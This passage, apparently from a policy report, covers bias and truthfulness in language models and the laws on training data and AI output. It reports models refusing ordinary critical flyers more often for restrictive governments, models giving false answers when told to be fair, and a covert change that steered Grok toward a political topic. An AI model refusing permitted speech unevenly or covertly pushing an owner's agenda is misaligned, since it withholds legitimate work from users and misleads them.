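US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Yet Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos showed women as younger than men, and that nine language models made the same association. They also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and perceived age. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

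Correcting this stereotype would not make a model less accurate, and neither would correcting the dialect prejudice described earlier, since a person's dialect is no evidence of laziness. But a false stereotype can come partly from accurate data. On the film database IMDb, the women pictured are on average 6.5 years younger than the men. A model that applies this age gap to accountants is generalizing from film stars to people the gap doesn't fit.

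Pay is a harder case. Men earn more than women on average, and a model that reports this is accurate. But *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that models suggested higher salary requests to men than to women in the same occupation. The experiment doesn't show that the models learned this difference from pay statistics. Even if they learned it from accurate statistics, a woman who followed the advice could end up with a lower salary, which would help sustain the pay gap.

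The pay gap therefore helps answer a question about how the world is, but it is a bad basis for answering one about how the world should be. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) calls these descriptive and normative questions. It suggests letting the user choose when a prompt could be either, such as a request to complete "The woman worked as". Google Translate does this by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify a gender.

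A model can give false answers if its developers treat every difference between groups as prejudice. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then tested models from late 2024 on questions where the differences matter. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when a prompt told them to be fair, they said that neither sex was overrepresented. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

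*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still tend to treat groups alike by default. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on normative questions only. Its remedy is to have the model first decide whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answer the question. This gave the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, so the models often had the ability to draw such distinctions but did not use it.

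But the tests themselves depend on a choice of values. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the number of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among college teachers. The test counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes all such efforts would be marked wrong without having made a factual error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute the values in their normative tests, and advise developers to choose the tests that suit their purpose.

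### When measures of fairness conflict

Standards of fairness can conflict when a model sorts people, even if its data are accurate. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. The program's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

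Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains this with a formula:

false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a lender refuses everyone a model flags as likely to default. The base rate is the share of a group who would default. Precision is the share of flagged people who would default, and the miss rate is the share of defaulters the model fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of reliable applicants it flags. In the table, the model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in one and 20% in the other.

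| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The lender can remove this difference only by giving up something else. Cutting group A's false-positive rate to 5% at the same precision would mean missing 80% of its defaulters. If the lender instead raised group B's rate to 20% at the same miss rate, half of the people refused in group B would have repaid.

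Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who would default have the same average score in both groups;
- people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

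Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, p. If the defaulters' average score is x and the others' is y, then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and so y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts everyone perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. The result also applies to human loan officers.

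Cleaner data and better training will usually not make a hiring or lending model satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so someone has to decide which errors matter most and who should bear them.

But the theorem doesn't justify treating identical applications differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 models treated matched applicants. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of bias, though they may overcorrect along the way.

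Success on one measure can also hide failure on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models generally rated women as more qualified than men but assigned men higher pay. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications and found that telling them to avoid bias did not consistently reduce racial disparities. Across the models, these instructions increased the disparity in how often the reason given for a refusal was "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest.

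The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova points out that courts want to predict crimes, but the data include only the ones that come to light. US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If they catch a larger share of offenders from one group, that group's reoffending rate will look higher relative to other groups' than it really is. Lenders have a similar problem, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

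A model can still answer factual questions about groups accurately. If a user asks what share of loans in each group went unpaid, the correct figures violate none of the three conditions, because the model isn't sorting anyone. Problems arise when it applies a group's figure to an individual. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tested models on 19 US statistics and on subjective questions designed to reveal biases in judgement. The models were especially prone to representativeness bias, which means judging someone by what seems typical of their group.

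### Choosing sources on contested questions

Many political questions combine disputed facts with disputed values, and a developer can't avoid influencing the answers. Even training on every available page favours whoever publishes the most. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers cannot achieve complete neutrality, and should not always want to, but that they can approximate it. According to the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, OpenAI aims for "objectivity", while Google's Gemini has been more reluctant than other models to discuss political figures and elections.

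If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a model could report what most economists think. This works best for factual matters, such as the likely effect on employment. But economists have no special authority to decide how many lost jobs higher pay would justify. An expert consensus can also be unreliable if dissenters risk their careers, because the experts might then say the same thing whether or not it was true.

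The model could instead give each side equal space. That is reasonable when the disagreement is about values, but on a factual question it can make a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one. Giving equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, would mislead readers about the evidence. A policy of equal space also gives interest groups a reason to manufacture controversy, since a claim only has to look like one side of a debate to get half the answer.

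Attribution, the third option, means saying who holds each view. "The trade unions support the increase" can be true whether or not the increase is a good idea. Bengio and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposal to rewrite training data as records of who claimed what. But a list of opinions doesn't much help a reader who wants to know which side is right, and the developer still has to choose whose opinions to include.

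Attribution also requires knowing where a view came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public corpus for text that overlapped heavily with news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a model would often have no way to trace the text to the state.

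Finally, the model could decline to answer. This prevents it from spreading a falsehood or promoting a party, but it also withholds well-established facts that could help the user decide. And if a model criticises some governments but refuses to criticise others, its refusals favour those others.

A sensible answer about the minimum wage would combine the first and third options. The model could report the evidence on employment, including how uncertain it is, and then explain who considers the trade-off worthwhile and why. The developer would still decide which experts and groups to include, but users could at least see that choice and object to it.

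### Governments that restrict speech

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) found that models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, using only English prompts sent from an Australian internet address.

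The prompts concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. It identified refusals with automated classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

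| What the prompt asked for | Refusals, places that permit criticism | Refusals, places that restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A text satirising or justifying violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap in the first row varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused at about the same rate for both groups. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the permissive places and 30% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (labeled Claude Sonnet 4 in the study) refused 16% and 59%, respectively. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles every time, but never one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

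Answers about restrictive governments were less likely than answers about permissive ones to recommend supporting the government, but also less likely to accept that there were good reasons to protest against it. Of the answers advising against protests in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk" in their explanation, compared with 12% for permissive places. The risk to protesters may therefore explain part of the difference, but it does not explain why all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about the Chinese authorities were favourable to them.

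Legal restrictions are not the only influence on refusal rates. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks. Each group has only five places, so one unusual case can noticeably change the average.

The study doesn't establish whether these patterns come from training text or from later training. The Oversight Board suspects both, with weak associations in the text explaining some differences and later training explaining the more consistent behaviour. The models' own explanations don't help, since Claude sometimes said it would not target any political leader but readily targeted others. Grok's lack of refusals doesn't show that its training text was free of such associations, because later training may have overridden them.

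Waight and colleagues did trace a related effect to training text. They further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

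Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. The Associated Press reported in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a later test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries. The less free a country's media were, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English.

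These results show that state media can influence a model through its training data, but they don't explain the refusals that the Oversight Board found in English. Waight's team also found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who worked on neither study, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Removing duplicates, as developers usually do, achieves only part of this.

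### When the owner's views are at stake

A company can also steer a model without changing its training data. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, had repeatedly promoted similar claims. As Waight and colleagues note, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. The company called the change unauthorised, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered it.

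Users noticed because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. A change that affected only answers about South Africa, or one that quietly removed some newspapers from the sources Grok searched, would have been much harder to notice. The US Federal Trade Commission has raised a similar concern about hidden ideological distortions in factual answers, though Calvert (2026) calls that concern speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Outsiders can look for such changes by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers, but they usually depend on the company to learn who made a change and why.

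## What can the law require of training data?

A company that trains a model knows far more about its data than outsiders do. Lawmakers can respond by setting a standard the data must meet or by making the company disclose what it used. The European Union's AI Act sets data standards for systems that help make important decisions about people, and requires disclosure for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California requires only disclosure, while China sets data standards for chatbots that serve the public.

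### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among its examples. The amended text on the Commission's *Article 10* page requires that, given the system's purpose, the data used to train, validate and test it be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and that they be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

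The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, would have required data to be free of errors and complete, which hardly any large dataset is. The final wording qualifies this requirement, so data with some errors can comply if the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has done what it could to remove them. The Commission's short summary of the article still omits the qualifiers, but it has no legal force.

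Whether training data is representative depends on where and for whom the system will work. Records of Irish job applicants might all be correct and still be a poor basis for software that sorts CVs in Portugal.

Providers must also manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Among other things, they have to consider:

- the origin of the data and the method of collection;
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning;
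- assumptions about what the data measure;
- gaps that would prevent compliance;
- biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The item on assumptions applies to the crime statistics discussed earlier, which leave out every crime that never came to light. The item on biases covers even accurate data. Suppose a firm's records are accurate and representative, and show that its managers promoted few women. A system trained on them may still discriminate. Article 10 requires the provider to look for such a bias and take appropriate measures against it if the bias is likely to cause harm.

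Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. If a company builds a CV sorter on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the CV sorter is a high-risk system and the company must meet the standard. It is unclear from the text how far this duty extends to the trillions of tokens OpenAI used for pretraining, which the company cannot inspect. Article 10 also sets no standard for the data used to train a general chatbot that answers questions about history or medicine.

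### The 2026 amendments

The EU changed these rules before they had begun to apply. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the amendments by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), attributes the change mainly to delays in producing the technical standards that were supposed to show companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. These delays made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

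The new dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

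No provider therefore has to comply with Article 10 yet, and there is no evidence of how well it works. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only delayed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The amendments did keep the same standard for data, with no change to the wording on errors, representativeness or the duty to look for bias.

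They did change who may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. To find out whether a CV sorter disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider may need to know the applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law generally bars companies from using. Article 10 originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amendments moved it to a new *Article 4a*, which allows such use only if it is strictly necessary and the provider meets six conditions:

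- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy;
- only authorised people have access;
- nobody else receives the data;
- the provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- the provider records why it needed the data.

The exception now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. A developer of a general-purpose model may therefore use sensitive data to check for bias, but this part of Article 4a creates no obligation to check.

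For language models, the wider permission may matter less than it seems. Many of the tests described earlier used invented people, such as applicants with matched résumés and different names. Where such tests are good enough, the first condition rules out using real people's data. A company may also have the data it needs and still be unable to build a system that doesn't discriminate, as *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, from the privacy association IAPP, points out.

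### Summaries of training data

For general-purpose models, the main public duty is in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy, keep technical documentation for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limitations. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page does not require the training data to be accurate or representative.

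Providers must use an official template for the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers the kinds and rough amounts of data, the sources, and some details of processing, such as the removal of illegal content. Providers that scrape the web must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. The Commission wants the summaries to help people exercise their rights, mainly under copyright law but also under laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. To protect trade secrets, the template requires less detail about some sources than about others.

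The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to meet it. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the model became available in the EU. The table covers the parts most relevant to accuracy and bias.

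| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | How much more |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl | Which versions of it, and the names of any other datasets |
| Websites crawled | Types of site, such as patent databases and government pages | The name of any site |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage", with many other languages | The share of each |
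| Filtering | Filters for "quality and safety" | What counts as quality, and how much text the filters removed |
| Text written by AI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of it | Its share of the corpus, and whether anyone checked it for errors |

A reader can learn almost nothing about accuracy from this. "Quality" could refer to factual checks, or to resemblance to conversations, instructions and explanations, as it did for the Olmo 3 corpus. The summary doesn't estimate how many statements in the training data are false or describe any attempt to find out. Even basic facts can be unclear. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but doesn't explain who collected the earliest pages.

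On bias, a reader can guess that the model will work better in English than in a language with little text online, but not how much better. The summary doesn't show which groups of people wrote the text or how often the text mentions them. Waight and colleagues searched a public corpus of training data and found articles scripted by the Chinese state. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that search for GPT-6 Astra, because the summary doesn't identify the websites or the versions of Common Crawl.

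The most useful detail is probably the list of models that wrote synthetic text. Since traits can pass from one model to a closely related one, researchers could test those three models for flaws that GPT-6 Astra may have picked up. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 attributes the synthetic text only to general types of model. It names more languages, including Basque and Breton, but gives no shares for them.

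Some of these gaps are due to the companies and others to the template. The template calls for domains, but *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that in August 2026 no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab also criticised OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 summary for omitting national, regional and demographic details of the data. The template does not cover the number of errors in the corpus, so even a complete answer would omit it.

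The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which scores up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and gives more weight to the important ones. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received an A and an A+. The grades apply to the summary, not the data, so a model trained entirely on propaganda could earn an A+ if its developer listed every source.

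### California and China

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that the summary must cover twelve categories, including how the developer acquired the data, whether they contain private or copyrighted material, and any cleaning or filtering. Like Article 53, the act requires a description of the data but sets no standard for them.

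The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic kept closely to the "high-level" wording. They gave general descriptions and left out details of particular datasets, PYMNTS reported in January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act violates the US Constitution by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

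China's rules set a standard for the data used to train generative AI services that companies offer to the public on the mainland. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. Providers must also take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

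In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that adds a numerical limit. Before collecting data from a source, a provider should check the source and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy" information. The provider should check again after collection and filter out any remaining unlawful content.

The limit concerns whether content is lawful, not whether it is accurate. Chinese law prohibits some falsehoods, such as rumours that disturb public order, but it also prohibits content that endangers national security or harms the nation's honour, and the authorities can judge that a true report does either. A website with many accurate articles on forbidden subjects could therefore fail the check, while one full of wrong historical dates could pass. The duty to improve accuracy has no comparable numerical threshold and requires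 effort, not a particular result.

Removing unlawful text can make a model less reliable. If a provider deletes every report of an embarrassing event, the model's answers about it won't reliably match what happened.

A limit of 5% for each source is also a weak defence against data poisoning. A source with a million pages could contain 50,000 unlawful ones and still pass, which is far more than a simple backdoor requires. Protection would then depend on later filtering, which will miss some documents.

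### What such rules can achieve

The best evidence that disclosure laws work is that companies have started to disclose. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including at least two from each of those companies. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching, and the lab believes another 46 models should have a summary but don't. Still, the change would be hard to explain without the threat of fines.

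Records of training data would also help after somebody discovers a flaw. If researchers found planted text in one version of Common Crawl, developers and regulators could work out which models had trained on it. Outsiders could check for problems that a developer had missed or preferred not to look for. Article 10 adds an incentive, since a provider required to examine its data for bias can't easily claim later that it knew nothing.

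Quality standards are weak because nobody can fully verify that a dataset meets them. A regulator can check whether a provider examined a dataset of job applications, and can sample the records for mistakes. But there is no practical way to establish that a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is as free of errors as possible, or even to agree on what an error is when the corpus contains novels, jokes and political arguments. The regulator would have to judge the provider's procedures instead, and even careful procedures can miss a popular misconception.

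Cost and secrecy are further objections. The EU itself concedes that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Data selection is one of the main ways developers compete, so a detailed description could help rivals. A list of crawled websites could also help someone who wants to plant text in training data. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their data.

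Orr's main criticism is that even a detailed list would leave out why the data are there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or set the order for collecting them. Research on crawlers suggests that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers also make many choices as they go along, and Orr argues that documentation written afterwards makes these choices look more orderly than they were. Readers then can't see that the developers could have chosen differently, which makes the choices harder to contest.

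But a company can make its reasons look better even more easily than its list of sources, and reasons are harder to check. If a developer said it had dropped certain newspapers to improve quality, outsiders could rarely prove otherwise. They can test a list of sources, for example by looking for the company's crawler in a website's visitor records. They can also discover the effects of a choice without knowing the motive. Stranisci and Hardmeier showed, without any explanation from developers, that common word filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

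Much of the vagueness that Orr criticises also comes from poor compliance, not from the idea of disclosure. Small developers have earned high grades with the same template, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded companies should be able to match them. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers that rely on open datasets have less to hide. Bria AI also earned high grades, but it trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure.

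Orr's criticism is more convincing for choices that no list of sources would reveal, such as how strict a filter is or which pages a crawler skips. Records that engineers make when they choose would be better evidence of those choices than a public explanation written later, and a regulator could read them without exposing trade secrets. Article 53 already lets the AI Office request technical documentation in confidence. An annex to the Act requires that documentation to cover how the developer selected its data and, where applicable, how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The public can't tell whether this documentation is more specific than the published summaries.

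## Can the law require AI systems to tell the truth?

Rules on training data can't prevent every false answer, since a model may give someone a made-up birthday even if that data contains no errors. Lawmakers could instead regulate the models' output. But a law against falsehoods requires someone with legal authority to decide what is false, and critics of such laws fear that power more than they fear the false answers.

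### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues want European law to create a duty of this kind. They worry less about spectacular mistakes than about small ones that only an expert would notice, which they call careless speech. In their definition, careless speech is text that answers a factual question, looks authoritative and has at least one of several faults. It may:

- contain a false or invented statement;
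- rely on one school of thought where several exist;
- leave out context that readers need;
- give no sign of uncertainty;
- cite no sources, or misrepresent the ones it cites.

An answer can therefore be careless even if every sentence in it is true. Wachter and colleagues give one example involving Scots, a language related to English. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the Scots Wikipedia by replacing the words of English sentences one at a time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote English with a comic accent. No individual could sue over this, but readers get a false idea of the language, and later models may learn from the same pages.

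European law has many rules against harmful speech, but most of them deal with harm to a particular person, such as a ruined reputation or a breach of privacy. Careless speech harms society gradually. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't prevent this, because its protection of free expression covers incorrect statements and it mainly binds public bodies. Private parties' duties to be truthful are usually specific to a profession or an industry. For example, an advertiser must describe a product accurately even if a chatbot wrote the advertisement. The company behind the chatbot works across every industry and has no general duty to be truthful.

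Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to tell the truth for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to minimise careless speech by bringing their models closer to reliable sources and drawing on a representative range of views, and the public would help decide how. The most promising legal basis they find is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory words that its autocomplete feature suggested after a person's name.

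That precedent supports only a much narrower duty. In its 2013 ruling, the court expected Google to act once somebody had reported a violation, not to check every suggestion in advance. People are unlikely to report an answer for leaving out a school of thought. Wachter and colleagues also accept that careless speech is not an objective concept and that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer qualifies. Such disagreement is tolerable in a design goal, but a company facing a fine would want a clearer test.

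### Negligent falsehood

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a narrower standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard ignores what the system intended. Laws against lying usually depend on a speaker's state of mind, which is hard to prove for a person and may not be a concept that applies to a chatbot.

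Under this standard, a made-up birthday would often be negligent, because a model can generate two answers and detect that they differ. Repeating the bixonimania hoax might be negligent too, since at least one of the fake papers stated that the disease was invented. An error that every available source shared would be excusable. The standard would become stricter as systems improved, so an answer that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent today. One-sided answers that contain no falsehood would generally pass, although Wachter and colleagues count them as careless speech.

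Evans and colleagues imagined institutions that would test AI systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards. They also warned that a government or political faction could capture such an institution and use it for censorship or propaganda. A captured institution would do more damage than a biased newspaper, because it could push every chatbot towards the same falsehood. China's rules on training data already require both accuracy and censorship.

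### False statements about a person

Existing law is most useful when a chatbot makes a false claim about an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also hiding other information about the person. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number of children.

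These cases show why the accuracy principle is hard to apply to language models. A company can correct a customer's address by changing a database entry, but a model has no such entry for the false claim about Holmen. A filter may hide the claim, but the weights that produced it stay the same. A task force of European data protection authorities wrote in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT that warning users about possible errors was helpful but did not satisfy the principle. The report imposed no penalty.

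In the United States, a warning can count for much more. A journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, for several reasons:

- ChatGPT's warnings, and the circumstances of the conversation, meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact;
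- the journalist had not believed it;
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault;
- Walters had suffered no loss that the law could compensate.

The ruling doesn't protect AI companies in every case, because another reader might believe a false claim and act on it. The activist Robby Starbuck brought a similar suit against Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, so the case left no ruling for later courts to follow.

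Both kinds of law require an official to decide whether a specific statement about one person is true, after hearing evidence from both sides. Courts have done this for centuries. Neither kind would help with a false claim about vaccines or the Scots language, because such a claim has no particular victim.

### The proposal on "suppressed accuracy"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has proposed addressing this question through advertising law. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which favours light national rules for AI over differing state laws. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order gave the agency 90 days to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC published its draft on 1 July 2026, almost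 four months late. It reported a 2–0 vote and invited comments until the end of the month (FTC, 2026).

The draft's theory has four steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output possible.
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue their own objectives, which usually include accuracy.
3. A company that deliberately steers the system towards some other objective, without disclosing it, is likely to mislead them.
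4. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

The main example of deception in the FTC's proposed policy statement is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to make up for "historical injustices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not consider errors such as hallucinations deceptive if they result from the limits of the technology, although a company could break the law by misstating how often they occur.

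A company could avoid liability by disclosing its objectives. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service probably wouldn't qualify. The law firm Steptoe points out that the draft gives little guidance on what would qualify. Companies could respond with a vague permanent banner that users soon ignore.

The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal in the government's official journal on 7 July. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is the agency's least binding tool, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026).

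### Colorado's two laws

The executive order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, as a law that could force models to give false results. The act covered systems that help make important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It required the developers of these systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, including disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. It also required businesses to tell people when such a system was involved in a decision about them. Moriarty notes that the act did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

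Colorado repealed and replaced the act after the order. According to Moriarty, the revised law measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights law. The FTC still objects that a developer could be liable if a customer's use of its product results in discrimination. A developer facing that risk might quietly adjust the output, which is the kind of steering the draft calls deceptive.

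Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but it's hard to find a conflict here. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that by the FTC's own reasoning about disclaimers, a company could comply with both laws if it adjusted its system as Colorado requires and disclosed that it had done so. The remaining argument is that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Moriarty points out that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this type of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. In its draft, the FTC claims only that federal law prevails "to the extent" of a conflict, which leaves open whether any state law conflicts with it.

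In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC makes the more basic objection that only Congress can override the states' AI laws in this way, and that Congress has refused to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. EPIC fears that the draft's threat to sue companies for obeying valid laws will discourage them from complying.

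### Claims about models and statements by them

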